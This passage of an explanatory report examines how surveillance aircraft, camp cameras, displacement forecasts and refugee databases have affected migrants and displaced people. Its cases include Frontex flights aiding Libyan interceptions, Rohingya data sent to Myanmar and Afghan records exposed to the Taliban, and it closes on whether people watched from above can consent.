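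The link between the drone and this boat is still an inference. None of the locations in the official list of interceptions matches the boat's, and the researchers found no survivor who had definitely been on board. Frontex's own database is stronger evidence about the day as a whole. It shows that Frontex aircraft detected five boats and that Libyan forces intercepted all five.

The drone's role is less clear in the case of a rubber dinghy carrying about 120 people. Alarm Phone, a hotline for people in distress at sea, told the Italian and Maltese rescue centres about it around 06:30. By 09:44, according to a man on the dinghy, the Libyan coast guard had phoned to ask for its position. The drone looped near the dinghy's likely course at 12:03. Libya therefore already knew about the boat, and the drone may only have helped the patrol find it.

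In data from 2021 and 2022, the researchers also found that the Libyan coast guard tended to intercept more boats on days when Frontex aircraft flew more hours. They found no correlation between flight hours and the death rate of people crossing, which they treat as evidence against Frontex's claim that the flights save lives.

Neither result proves much by itself. More boats leave in calm weather, when aircraft and patrol boats can also go out more easily, so flights and interceptions would probably rise together even if Frontex told Libya nothing. If Frontex flies more when the crossing is most dangerous, its flights could save lives without the statistics showing it. Deaths are also hard to count, since a boat can sink without anyone knowing it had left.

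Records of individual incidents give a better measure. Libya returned 32,400 people in 2021, and the researchers used these records to attribute almost a third of those returns to Frontex's sightings. Libya might have found some of the boats anyway, as it might have found the dinghy, so the number of people returned only because of Frontex is probably lower.

Frontex replies that its surveillance saves lives and that maritime law obliges it to alert the responsible coastal authorities. The first point is reasonable, because rescuers can't help people on a boat that nobody has seen. But Human Rights Watch and its partner asked Frontex to alert every ship near a boat in trouble, not to stop flying. The dispute is therefore mostly about who receives the alerts, and Frontex doesn't explain in its reply why a charity ship 30 miles away shouldn't get them.

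### What has come out since 2022

Lighthouse Reports' *2,200 Frontex emails to Libya* describes a letter in which the agency's director acknowledged that it had given Libya the locations of migrant boats about 2,200 times in three years. It usually did so by email. Internal reports showed that Frontex aircraft had observed Libyan officers beating people at sea on three occasions, and that the drone had recorded an officer shooting at a wooden boat to make it stop. Frontex told the journalists that it decided to share locations "with a heavy heart". Arab News' *EU's border agency has a duty to inform Libya's coast guard* (2024) reports that Frontex's director intended to continue sharing them.

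TRT World describes an investigation of interceptions by a Libyan militia's boat in Maltese waters, after Frontex and Malta had shared coordinates. In every case the investigators analysed, merchant ships were much closer than the militia, so Frontex had other possible rescuers.

More recent complaints are about information missing from the maydays. Site36 (2026) reports that on 5 and 12 July 2025 Frontex broadcast the positions of two boats, carrying about 40 and 75 people, without their course or speed. The crew of a charity's aircraft asked for these details by radio and got no answer. Charity ships set off, but the Libyan coast guard reached both boats first.

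The omission could matter because it could leave rescuers with a much larger area to search. Suppose a rescue ship needs three hours to reach a boat that can travel at up to 7 knots. If the crew knows only the boat's last position, the boat could be anywhere within 21 nautical miles of it, an area of about 1,400 square nautical miles. If they also know that it was heading within 10 degrees of north at 5 to 7 knots, the area shrinks to about 40 square nautical miles.

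Site36 presumes that Libya received the missing details but has no direct evidence, and the Libyan boats may simply have been closer. Frontex told a member of the European Parliament that a mayday always includes course and speed when staff can determine them reliably, but it also said that maritime protocols don't require them. Nobody can check what Frontex sent on those two days, because it keeps no recordings of its radio traffic.

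Some things have improved. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Search and rescue operations in the Central Mediterranean and fundamental rights* (2026) reports that charities increasingly receive alerts from Frontex, and that Frontex's rights monitors now work in its control room. But Libya intercepted and returned 27,000 people in 2025, up from 21,800 in 2024. At least 1,430 people died or disappeared in the Mediterranean in the first half of 2026.

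The agency's fundamental rights officer heads those monitors, and Frontex (2026) published his annual report in July. He considers the flights critically important for saving lives, but calls sharing sightings with countries accused of serious abuses "an issue of serious concern". Both views are plausible, because the same flight can prevent a drowning and lead to a beating.

Surveillance aircraft can't pull people out of the water, so even a prompt sighting may not save anyone. In June 2023, hundreds of people drowned when a crowded fishing boat capsized off Greece. Eurac Research notes that Frontex had spotted the boat hours earlier. Flights can also serve purposes other than rescue. According to a Border Forensics study published by asile.ch (2026), the authorities present aerial surveillance in the English Channel mainly as support for rescue, but flight paths and official documents showed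 that most of it helped direct police patrols on land and gather evidence for prosecutions.

### Cameras in Greek camps

People who reach the Greek islands may live in a reception centre with a surveillance system called Centaur. It combines fixed cameras and drones with software that analyses behaviour, according to EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. A companion system, Hyperion, checks fingerprints when people enter or leave.

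Software that analyses behaviour generally alerts a guard when it detects movements that its designers associate with trouble, such as people running or a crowd forming. Crowds also form when food is delivered, so the software's usefulness depends on how often it confuses harmless gatherings with trouble. Residents bear the consequences of these errors, since guards may approach them while they queue for lunch.

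The Hellenic Data Protection Authority learned of Centaur at the end of 2021, through the government's decision to introduce it. A committee of the European Parliament then asked the authority for information, and civil society groups asked it to investigate. In April 2024, the authority fined the migration ministry €175,000, including €100,000 for failing to assess properly, before buying and introducing the systems, how they would affect people's privacy and other rights. EU law requires this assessment so that an organisation can change or abandon a risky system while doing so is still cheap.

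Solomon's *Heavy fine for the Ministry of Migration’s surveillance systems* (2024) notes that its reporters had revealed the missing safeguards before the fine. Computer Weekly quotes the authority's finding of "serious shortcomings". But the EDPB, the EU's board of data protection regulators, published a summary that lists an infringement and a fine, with no ban on either system. The ministry could therefore keep the cameras if it corrected the failings. It is unclear how far it has done so, or how much of the behaviour analysis is in use today.

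### Forecasting who will flee

Aid agencies also try to predict how many people will leave home. The Danish Refugee Council has used a model called Foresight, which it built with IBM, since 2020. The council's *DRC Foresight Model* (2020), written for a UN review, defines the output as total forced displacement from a given country one to three years ahead, including both refugees and people who stay within the country's borders. Foresight works from national statistics and doesn't track anyone, although its makers chose the statistics after studying interviews with thousands of people on the move.

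Nair, Madsen and Kjærum (2023), in *An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment*, explain how it works. The inputs are indicators of conflict, employment, food, education, governance and so on, numbering over 120 at the time and 148 in the Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026). Many arrive late, so the program first fills in the missing recent values by extending each indicator's own trend. Call the resulting list of numbers for one country x. The forecast for h years ahead is

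ŷ(h) = f(h, x)

where f is a separate model for each value of h. Each model consists of many small decision trees, and each new tree corrects the errors that the earlier ones left. The program also gives a range around the forecast, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. If it works, the true figure should fall inside the range about half the time, but the team did not have enough data to check.

In tests on past data, one-year forecasts were off by an average of 6.9% of the actual figure for Afghanistan and 8.1% for Myanmar. Three-year forecasts were off by 7.6% for Afghanistan and 20.0% for Myanmar, where the data are poorer. When the developers compared Foresight with experts' projections in 13 countries after the launch, Foresight did better in nine. According to the council, as reported in Arab News' *Why aid agencies are forecasting a sharp rise in forced displacement*, more than half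 of its one-year forecasts have been less than 10% off.

These errors sound smaller than they are because the total number of displaced people changes slowly. Suppose a country has 5 million displaced people and another 300,000 flee in a year. A forecast of no change would be wrong by 300,000 out of 5.3 million, or 5.7%, even though it missed everyone who fled that year. Nair and colleagues compared Foresight with a no-change forecast and found the no-change forecast very competitive for long crises such as Afghanistan's.

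The forecast for 2025 shows the same problem on a larger scale. Hürriyet Daily News' *Forcibly displaced to surge by 6.7 mln in 2025-2026* reports that the council expected an increase of 4.2 million people that year. According to Egeland's *117.8 million people displaced* (2026), the world total instead fell from 123.2 million to 117.8 million. If the 4.2 million was a net increase, the forecast was about 9.6 million too high, an error of only 8% of the actual total even though it predicted a rise and the total fell. The comparison is rough because Foresight covers 27 countries, which account for 93% of the world's displaced people. Totals also fall when people go home, and a model built on what drives people out seems poorly suited to predicting that.

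Nair and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the model. It tends to underestimate displacement in the coming year, which makes the 2025 result unusual. It would have missed the flight of the Rohingya from Myanmar in 2017, the kind of event aid agencies most need to be warned about. It also can't capture some of the reasons people give for leaving; many told interviewers that they left because others were leaving.

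UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, tried to forecast over a much shorter period in Somalia with Project Jetson. According to UN Global Pulse, its inputs included violent incidents, deaths, wages, prices, unusual weather and earlier movements, and its developers extended the forecasts from one month ahead to three. The dashboard in UNHCR's *Project Jetson* shows expected arrivals as moderate, high or critical. UNHCR measures error as the average difference between the predicted and actual number of arrivals. A planner can use that figure directly, because an error of 2,000 arrivals means having tents for 2,000 people too many or too few.

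#### Sending aid or closing the route

The Danish Refugee Council uses Foresight to plan staff and budgets and to show donors where money is short. Its latest forecast is for more than 4 million newly displaced people by the end of 2027, according to Reuters' *Danish Refugee Council warns 4 million more face displacement as aid drops* (2026).

Border agencies also forecast migration, but for a different purpose. osna.fm's *Frontex Warns of Migration Surge*, which relies on the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*, describes an internal Frontex analysis of the route from Libya to Crete. Crossings had tripled in 2025, and Frontex expected the pressure to continue. It recommended an EU agreement with Libya and stronger deterrents.

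The same expectation could have justified sending doctors, buses and drinking water to Crete. Frontex's fundamental rights officer found that people its vessels rescued and landed in Greece in 2025 often met poor conditions, including a lack of water, food and toilets. A forecast of arrivals is no more a reason for one response than for the other, but the agency that commissions it will normally recommend the kind of work it exists to do.

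### Cameras at Gaza's food sites

In May 2025 the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an American organisation with Israeli backing, began handing out food in Gaza. Israel had blocked all supplies for the previous two and a half months. AP's *U.S. contractors say their colleagues are firing live ammo* (2025) relies on anonymous accounts from two American security contractors who had worked for the operation. They mostly described gunfire and stun grenades, but also surveillance of the people who came to the sites for food.

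Both said that cameras filmed every distribution, and that American analysts and Israeli soldiers watched the footage together in a control room on the Israeli side of the border. One of them said that some of the cameras had facial recognition. He said that if a person of interest was already in the system, their name and age appeared on the screen, and the soldiers compared these details with their own drone footage. He also said that managers told staff to photograph anyone who looked "out of place", without explaining what that meant, and that the photographs went into the database.

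Safe Reach Solutions, the company running the sites, said accusations of intelligence gathering were false and that it had never used biometrics. It said it coordinated movements with Israel, as any aid group in Gaza must. An Israeli security official told AP that the army neither developed nor operated security screening systems inside the sites. The official's statement could still be true if a contractor ran the software and soldiers watched the results from outside Gaza. In a later statement, also reported by AP, the foundation called the claims "categorically false" and described the main source as a disgruntled contractor dismissed for misconduct. But its specific rebuttals concerned the shooting.

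Some of these claims have much better evidence than others. AP saw an internal company report from June about a "POI Mugs Card", with photographs, taken at the sites, of Palestinians whom staff considered persons of interest. That is hard to reconcile with a denial of all intelligence gathering. Before the sites opened, *Revealed* (Blau and Czerny, 2025) had reported that the company was urgently recruiting former intelligence staff to analyse images from satellites, drones and cameras.

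Facial recognition may well have been in use, but the evidence is weaker and so far nobody has proved it. The evidence consists of one contractor's word and some video streams labelled "analytics", which could also describe crowd-counting software. AP could not verify the claim. The contractor didn't know where the names in the system came from or what happened to the information afterwards.

The uncertainty itself did some harm to the people in the queue. A hungry man who has heard that the cameras recognise faces has to decide whether his family can go without the food. If he shares a name with a fighter, or was once photographed at a checkpoint, he may reasonably stay away even if the rumour is false.

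### Is the tool neutral?

One defence of all these systems is that a camera or a forecast is neutral and only its user matters. A fair test is to keep the tool the same, change who receives its output, and see how much of the harm disappears.

Frontex's drone does fairly well on this test. With the same aircraft and video, Frontex could have radioed Sea-Watch 3 on 30 July 2021, and the men in the wooden boat might have been taken to Sicily instead of Tripoli. The charities' recent experience also shows that Frontex can send alerts to more people without buying anything.

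The decision to use aircraft affected who picked people up at sea. Border Forensics notes that European ships withdrew from the central Mediterranean as surveillance flights increased. A ship's crew that finds people in distress has to take them on board and land them somewhere safe, but an aircraft can only pass on a message. Someone else then has to pick them up, and close to the Libyan coast that is often Libya.

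A facial recognition system of the kind the contractor described would do much worse. Handing out food requires counting people and boxes, not knowing anyone's name. A charity might use facial recognition to stop people from collecting twice, but a list of persons of interest helps only someone who is looking for them. If an honest charity took over the cameras, the list would do almost nothing for hungry people and would remain available to the next operator.

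More detailed forecasts are more useful to both aid workers and border guards. A border guard could hardly use a national total for 2027 to decide which beach to watch. A monthly estimate of arrivals in one region, which is closer to what Jetson offered, could help someone decide where to send a water truck or a patrol. Designers can therefore limit misuse by publishing no more detail than the aid work needs, although less detail also makes it harder to decide where to send aid.

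The effect of cameras in camps depends on what their software detects. The Greek ministry bought a security system, so its software detects disorder. Engineers could presumably train similar software to detect a long queue at a water tap or an ambulance that can't get through the gate, but someone would have to ask for that and pay for it.

Even where the risks depend mostly on who uses the surveillance, a responsible user may lose control of the information by sharing it. Frontex (2026) expects its aerial surveillance to support 12 countries by the end of the year, up from eight in May. According to BalticWind.EU (2026), its aircraft had by then flown more than 5,060 hours in 2026 and contributed to about 7,900 detections. Joint flights with Cabo Verde began in November 2025 and may later cover the waters of Senegal and Mauritania. Before those flights started, the fundamental rights officer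 had asked for a plan to reduce the risks, because some of the coast guards receiving the coordinates may lack rescue boats or have poor human rights records. It is unclear how much of that plan was in place when the flights began.

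## Where have records about refugees and displaced people ended up?

Satellite images can show how many shelters a camp has, but not who lives in them. Aid agencies and governments find that out by registering people on the ground, often recording their fingerprints, iris scans and home village. Such records have reached a government that refugees had fled, the Taliban, unidentified hackers and a Facebook group. Thieves or careless officials caused some of these transfers, but two governments agreed to the largest one.

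There is good evidence that the records moved but much weaker evidence of what happened to people as a result, partly because people who are arrested seldom learn how the police found them.

### From Bangladesh to Myanmar

After the Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 2017, the two governments agreed that Myanmar would check who was eligible to return. Bangladesh's own first registration had not collected enough detail for this, so from June 2018 it ran a joint registration with UNHCR. Staff recorded each family's members, home village and relatives abroad, and took photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. Refugees received a "Smart Card", which they needed for food and health care.

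According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names between 2018 and 2021, along with photographs, thumbprint images and other details. Myanmar reportedly approved about 42,000 people for return. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had no part in drawing up the lists, but acknowledged that the data in the lists sent from 2019 on came from the joint registration, in non-digital form.

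The researchers interviewed 24 refugees, 21 of whom had learned they were on a list only after Myanmar approved them. All 21 left their huts and hid in other camps for fear of being sent back. One said Bangladeshi security forces had threatened to bulldoze his family's hut. Another had heard his name was also on a Myanmar government list of suspected militants, and he worried that the approval was a trap. An aid worker said camp leaders had tried and failed to force families onto buses in November 2018.

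These interviews show that the lists frightened people into leaving their homes, but not how many left. They also don't link all of the harm to UNHCR's records. If UNHCR's data entered the lists only in 2019, the attempt to fill buses in 2018 must have relied on other records, probably Bangladesh's own. The link to UNHCR is clearest for the 12 of the 21 people in hiding who first appeared on the lists in 2019.

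As of June 2021, Bangladesh had not forced any of the listed refugees back to Myanmar. UNHCR said its staff had looked for harm to refugees or their families and found none, but some refugees had hidden from the authorities, which could itself count as harm. Forced return remained a reasonable fear because Bangladesh had forced Rohingya back in the 1970s and 1990s.

UNHCR's *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) said that staff had asked refugees separately about sharing their data with Myanmar, and that those who refused got the same aid. Only one of the 24 refugees interviewed remembered being asked, so it is doubtful that they meaningfully consented.

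Myanmar was still using the lists in April 2025, when its government told Bangladesh that it had found 180,000 of the 800,000 people on lists submitted between 2018 and 2020 eligible to return. BSS's *Myanmar starts confirming Rohingyas' eligibility for return with first list of 180,000* (2025) adds that it was checking the photographs and names of another 70,000. The military had overthrown Myanmar's elected government after Bangladesh sent the lists, so even refugees who willingly shared their details in 2018 had not agreed to give them to the junta.

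Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugees off food aid list* reports that UNHCR stated in June 2025 that it does not share Rohingya biometric data with Myanmar. This can be literally true, since Bangladesh sent the lists to Myanmar, but it would mislead a refugee about where his thumbprint may be.

In 2017, the researcher Zara Rahman warned that such data could drive unwilling returns, that refugees might think their aid depended on providing it, and that nobody could get it back afterwards. She later wrote in *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done* that her fears had come true. The interviews support her warning about aid, and Myanmar's continued use of the lists supports her warning that the data couldn't be taken back. But the evidence of unwilling returns is limited to threats and failed attempts.

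### The aid register at the passport office

Refugee data can be put to new uses without leaving the country. Bangladesh's Election Commission wanted the refugee database to keep Rohingya off the voter rolls. According to *EC still unable to access 'Rohingya database'* (2025), UNHCR had still not given the commission access in August 2025, despite an agreement that March. The government has since connected the refugee database to its national identity card system.

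UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* lists the bodies that will be able to see refugees' details through a new government database, including the Election Commission, the passport department and the telecommunications regulator. UNHCR stresses that it will share no new categories of data, but officials can still use the same fingerprints for a new purpose. Refugees may benefit, because the government plans to let them buy SIM cards legally. But refusing to let the authorities process their data "may lead to deregistration" and the loss of aid.

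UNHCR also says Bangladesh has promised not to pass the data to Myanmar. UNHCR will find that promise harder to enforce now that government departments can look up refugees in a database the government built.

Bangladeshi citizens are among the first people known to have trouble with the link between refugee records and passport checks. Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief* describes Mostak Mia, a labourer who sheltered three refugee families in his home in 2017. He later illegally registered his own family as refugees to get relief. His son Mizanur, now 21, recently applied for a passport to work in Saudi Arabia. The passport office matched his fingerprints to the refugee database and turned him away.

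About 1,000 people have applied to have their names removed. In two camp areas, at least 420 of around 500 Bangladeshi families are in the database. Some adults paid bribes to be included, but many of those now applying for passports were children at the time. The software correctly matched Mizanur's fingerprints, but the register was wrong, and the error had little effect until the passport office could see it.

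The link also catches Rohingya who apply for passports with false Bangladeshi papers, which is one of its purposes. A government may reasonably want to stop this, but by registering for food, a stateless refugee may have lost one of the few ways to leave.

Even a correct register can hurt people if the software makes a false match. UNHCR used iris scans in Afghanistan to stop returning refugees from collecting a cash grant twice, and refused anyone whose iris was already in the database. PRIO's *Contingency Planning in the Digital Age* puts the database at well over four million images and warns that people the software wrongly matched had no way to appeal. If the software wrongly matched two different people's irises only once in 100 million comparisons, checking each newcomer against four million images would still wrongly deny the grant to about 4% of newcomers.

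### What the Taliban inherited

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Afghanistan had several databases that foreign governments had paid for or helped to build. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* examined six of them. It isn't clear how many the Taliban could read.

*Policy Context Review* (Rimmer, 2025), a study for the British government by a retired intelligence official, concluded that the former Afghan government's biometric data "are all believed to have transferred" to the Taliban. A volunteer caseworker who helps Afghans linked to British forces, whom the House of Commons Defence Committee calls Person A, contradicted this in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), saying that the main biometric database went down as Kabul fell.

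| Records | What they held | Evidence that the Taliban got them | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIIDE, American handheld scanners | Fingerprints, irises and faces, with several thousand profiles stored on each device | A former commander said the Taliban scanned him with one in November 2021 | None, but a captured device may hold only local profiles |
| Interior ministry biometric database | Soldiers, police and criminal suspects, and applicants for passports and government jobs | Rimmer reports that it is believed to have transferred | Person A says it was gone |
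| Army and police payroll | About half a million records with at least 40 fields each, including relatives | An unnamed former official said they had it | A former adviser heard that the US removed the servers a week before Kabul fell, while Person A says someone deleted the records about three weeks after |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' biometrics, home addresses and cars | Judges inferred it from searches and an arrest | None reported |

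The two accounts of how the payroll records escaped the Taliban contradict each other, and both are second-hand. The commander's experience is more informative. He said his captors threatened to kill him if the scan showed he had been in the military, but they found no match and released him after 12 days. The interior ministry's database held the biometrics of former soldiers, so a scanner connected to it would probably have identified him. His captors may have been searching only the scanner's own memory, which would be consistent with Person A's account.

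The best evidence of harm concerns ordinary personnel files. Rimmer cites research by Human Rights Watch showing that between August and October 2021 the Taliban used employment records left by the former government to find security personnel, whom they arrested and executed. Evidence that biometrics led to an arrest is weaker. Judges told Human Rights Watch about a colleague in Bamiyan whom officials arrested when he tried to renew his passport. The judges had read in a Telegram group that his fingerprints helped identify him. Another judge said the Taliban had come to her mother's house. She believed only the court's payroll system contained that address, though a neighbour could also have told them.

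The danger was foreseeable. In 2016, Afghan media reported that insurgents had stopped a bus and used a fingerprint scanner to pick out soldiers. Many Afghans took precautions. Five of the six judges whom Human Rights Watch interviewed hid their profession when they applied for electronic identity cards, and a former deputy commander registered as a farmer. A false job title protects people from someone reading the identity card database, but not from someone who can match their fingerprints with army records.

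### The British spreadsheet

In February 2022, an employee of Britain's Ministry of Defence sent out a spreadsheet that seemed to cover about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain because of their work with its forces. It actually contained details of more than 18,500 applications, according to UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy say MPs*. The ministry found out in August 2023, after somebody posted part of the list in a Facebook group. It obtained a court order that banned reporting of both the leak and the order itself, so most of the people on the list learned about the leak only when the court lifted the order in July 2025.

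According to Judiciary of England and Wales (2025), the court acted after Rimmer's review concluded that the Taliban probably already had the key information, so the leak was unlikely to raise the risk to the people on the list by much. If Person A is right in the dispute over the old databases and the Taliban had only fragments, a list of people who claimed to have worked with Britain was more useful to them than Rimmer assumed.

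Rimmer's conclusion also has support that doesn't depend on the databases. Neighbours usually knew who had served with foreign forces, the Taliban seemed more interested in current opponents than former ones, and he found no clear evidence that the Taliban had the spreadsheet. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said that Person A had been the only source to describe a deliberate campaign of revenge killings, and that he had looked for corroboration and found none. His testimony about the killings doesn't settle whether the biometric database survived.

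A survey for the same inquiry points the other way. Arab News' *Dozens of Afghans say colleagues, relatives killed after UK data breach* reports that researchers questioned 350 Afghans affected by the leak, 231 of whom said the ministry had told them it had exposed their data. Of those 231, 49 said that relatives or colleagues had been killed because of it. That is about one in five, but it can't be used to estimate deaths, because respondents couldn't know why the killers chose their victims and several may have been describing the same death. Former officials and soldiers were also being killed for other reasons. Rawadari, an Afghan human rights group, documented 91 killings of former government employees and their relatives in 2024.

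Person A told MPs that nobody could ever prove whether the list was the reason people were hunted. That seems right, and it makes both confident accounts suspect. The leak didn't involve sophisticated technology. In a passage that EIN quotes, the committee blamed the leak on unsuitable tools, weak procedures and poor training.

### The Red Cross intrusion

In January 2022 the ICRC announced that hackers had accessed the personal data of more than 515,000 people. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had collected the records to reconnect families. The records covered people separated by war, migration or disaster, missing people and their relatives, and people in detention. They included names, locations and contact details.

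According to the ICRC's account, published in February 2022, the hackers got in on 9 November 2021 through a flaw in software that handles logins. The software company had already released a fix, but the ICRC hadn't installed it in time. Once inside, the hackers disguised themselves as legitimate users and administrators, which let them read the data even though it was encrypted. The ICRC detected them 70 days after the break-in. Some of their code would run only on the ICRC's own servers, so they had targeted the ICRC deliberately.

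The hackers' motive is less clear. The ICRC did not name a culprit, received no ransom demand and found no sign at the time that anybody had published or traded the records. It assumed that the hackers had copied the data. A government looking for an exile could use the name and phone number of a sister who is searching for him, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

The known harm came when the ICRC responded to the attack by taking the affected systems offline, which disrupted a service that had been reuniting an average of 12 missing people a day with their families. Keeping the systems running would have left the records exposed, so people looking for relatives stood to be harmed either way.

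### Palantir and the World Food Programme

The dispute over the World Food Programme (WFP) and Palantir is about the risk of a leak, not a known one. In February 2019 the WFP, the UN's food aid agency, announced a five-year, $45 million agreement with Palantir, an American data analysis company whose customers include US intelligence and immigration agencies. The WFP wanted to combine its scattered data to buy and deliver food more cheaply. It said a tool the two had already built had saved more than $30 million.

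More than 60 organisations and individuals signed an open letter asking the World Food Programme (WFP) to reconsider its agreement with Palantir and publish the terms. They feared that Palantir would learn about vulnerable people from data that looked harmless. The WFP replied that Palantir would not have access to information that could identify the people the agency fed, and could not use the agency's data for its own purposes.

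Nobody has publicly shown that Palantir broke these terms, and cheaper deliveries mean more food for the same money. But the WFP's assurance concerned records of individuals, while the critics also worried about delivery data. This data contains no names but shows how much food goes where and when, and planning software needs it to work.

### Three harmless files

Combining pieces of information can reveal something that none of them reveals alone. This is known as the mosaic effect. Suppose that an invented camp houses 20,000 people, 1,200 of whom (6%) belong to a minority that an armed group wants to attack. Three organisations publish three files, none of which contains a name:

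- **A camp map**, for water engineers, shows 16 numbered blocks and four food distribution points.
- **A distribution schedule**, for residents, shows that Block 8 collects food at the eastern point from 9 to 10 on Tuesdays.
- **An ethnic breakdown**, from a health survey, shows that 1,080 of the 1,200 people in Block 8 belong to the minority.

Without the files, an attacker who picked a queue at random would expect about 6% of the people in it to be from the minority. With the map, the survey and the schedule, he knows that the queue at the eastern point on Tuesday at nine will be about 90% minority, and he can see which road leads there. If each of the block's 240 households sends one person, about 216 members of the minority will be in that queue. The map and the survey alone would show where the group lives, and the schedule adds the hour when many of its members will be outside in one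 place.

Each organisation could check its own file, find no personal data in it and publish it in good faith. Only someone with all three files could see the danger, and in a large camp there may be nobody on the aid workers' side who has them all.

Withholding the map would do little good, because anyone who can buy a sharp satellite image can draw one, and software can already outline shelters in real camps. Residents need the schedule. The ethnic breakdown is the hardest file for an outsider to reconstruct, and the health survey probably doesn't need to publish it block by block. If the survey reported Blocks 5 to 8 together, and the other three blocks housed 3,600 people, none of them from the minority, the published minority share would fall from 90% to 22.5%. The attacker could no longer tell which of the four queues to target, unless somebody in the camp told him.

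## Can people watched from above consent, and what protects them if they cannot?

People watched by satellite can't give valid consent under data protection law, and people watched by drone rarely can. Monitoring without consent isn't always wrong, but the watchers have to justify it in some other way, and usually nobody else checks the justification. The codes for humanitarian work are voluntary. Binding privacy law protects identifiable individuals, but not a village as a group. The UN agencies that hold some of the most sensitive records are immune from lawsuits.

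### Why nobody can consent to a satellite

Consent is valid only if the person knows what she is agreeing to, can refuse without suffering for it, and can change her mind later.

A resident of El Fasher could not give free and informed consent to the satellite images taken of the city. She couldn't know who had ordered an image, why, or who would receive it, and the analysts couldn't tell her because they didn't know who she was. *Drones/UAVs and remote sensing* (Marelli, 2024), a chapter of the Red Cross handbook on data protection, treats consent as not freely given whenever people aren't free to enter or leave the area. The RSF's wall took that freedom from everyone inside. If the resident later asked the Yale lab to delete its picture, the satellite company would still have the original and could sell it to somebody else.

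An image also covers everyone in a town at once, so one person's refusal must either block it for the whole town or have no effect. If each of 10,000 residents independently had a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be about 1 in 22,000. Requiring unanimous consent would therefore ban nearly all images of towns, while a majority vote would override the people with the most to fear.

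Drones fly low enough that their operators can at least try to tell people they are being watched. Marelli suggests putting the organisation's mark on the aircraft, announcing flights on local radio and explaining them to community leaders. These measures inform people but don't give them a real choice, because they may be unable to leave and can't see which sensors the drone carries. Flying higher, one of the recommended privacy measures, makes faces harder to recognise but makes consent slightly harder, because people are less likely to notice the drone and so can't object to it.

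Asking community leaders to agree on everyone's behalf doesn't solve the legal problem, because consent has to come from the individual. It can also put the leaders in danger. In one of Marelli's examples, leaders approve flights over a large area, and the drone happens to film something illegal. The group responsible then goes looking for the leaders who let it in.

### Consent in exchange for aid

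Aid agencies that register people face to face can explain what they are collecting and ask for agreement, but someone who has to accept an iris scan to eat has no real choice. Under data protection practice, an agency therefore can't count a person's agreement as consent if it couldn't provide the aid without the data. It needs another legal ground, and it still has to explain what it is doing and let people object.

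Relying on consent rather than another legal ground changes who answers for the decision, because it puts the risk on the hungry person who signed instead of requiring the agency to weigh that risk itself. UNHCR defended itself over the Rohingya lists partly by saying that refugees had agreed, but their consent would have been doubtful even if more of them had remembered being asked.

Genuine consent also covers less than agencies may assume. Raymond (2017), in *Beyond “Do No Harm” and Individual Consent*, argues that consent to the use of one dataset becomes invalid when an organisation combines it with others, unless the person agreed to that too. A refugee who answers a survey about water hasn't agreed to have her answers mapped with satellite images and phone records. Removing names may not protect people much. Raymond cites a study of phone records in which four approximate places and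 times were enough to single out 95% of the people in the data.

### Watching on other legal grounds

Since consent is "generally unrealistic" for drones, Marelli sets out other grounds on which aid agencies can process personal data. The same reasoning can apply to satellites.

An agency can rely on **vital interest** when it needs the data to protect something essential to the life, health, dignity or security of the person concerned or someone else. Searching for a missing person with a drone would most likely qualify. Mapping an area with no particular emergency most likely wouldn't, because the map has no direct connection to the residents' survival. The agency has to show that the drone will help, or probably will.

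**Public interest** applies when the work is an important part of a mandate that the organisation holds under national or international law. UNHCR, the WFP and the ICRC all have such mandates. This ground suits large, planned operations where it may be unclear whether anyone's life depends on a particular record.

Both grounds require the data to be necessary, not just convenient. According to CartONG's training sheet *Legal Bases for Data processing*, an organisation that could reasonably achieve the same purpose without the data has no legal ground for using it.

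UNHCR's drone flights over displacement sites in Niger are fairly easy to justify. According to UNHCR, the images helped it and its partners plan water systems, latrines, schools and health care, which is plainly part of its mandate. They also helped staff register displaced people. Agencies may reuse data only for purposes compatible with the original one. Finding families missing from an aid list probably qualifies, but giving the same images to an army looking for deserters would not.

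The Yale lab would find the test harder to pass. A university has no mandate under international law, so it would need to rely on vital interest or on "legitimate interest", the ground for work that furthers an organisation's own mission. Legitimate interest gives way when people's rights outweigh it. If neither vital nor public interest applies, and people can't learn of the monitoring or object to it, Marelli finds it difficult to imagine cases where their rights wouldn't prevail. That leaves vital interest, which applies only if the images will probably help somebody. There is little evidence that monitoring prevents attacks, and this weakens the lab's legal case as well as its practical one. Helping aid workers find displaced families is a better argument for vital interest.

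Keeping the images raises another conflict. An organisation should normally delete or anonymise personal data once they have served their purpose, but a prosecutor may need them 20 years later, as happened in the Darfur trials. Marelli allows archiving if the organisation protects the data properly. Even so, a group that collected images to warn people should be able to say on what ground it still has them, because convicting attackers is a different purpose.

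### Why the rules miss a village

Most satellite analysts never have to make these arguments, because only personal data requires legal grounds. The ICRC's rules define a "data subject" as an individual who can be identified, directly or indirectly, and EU law uses nearly the same definition. In a 30-centimetre image, a head seen from above covers less than one pixel. Kannegieter (2023) writes in *Privacy and Veracity Implications of the Use of Satellite Imagery* that some satellites can recognise faces, but no commercial satellite image is nearly detailed enough.

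An image can still identify somebody through context. Kannegieter gives the better example of a car in a driveway, which reveals when its owner is at home. In most pictures of a village, though, nobody stands out, and the rules for personal data mostly don't apply. Suppose that 300 displaced people are living in an isolated valley:

| What somebody publishes | Does it identify an individual? | What an attacker learns |
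|---|---|---|
| One resident's name and the position of his hut | Yes, so the rules apply | Where to find one person |
| A sharp image of the 60 huts, with coordinates | Usually not | Where to find all 300 |
| A report that the people in the valley belong to a particular ethnic group | No | Whether they are the people he wants to attack |

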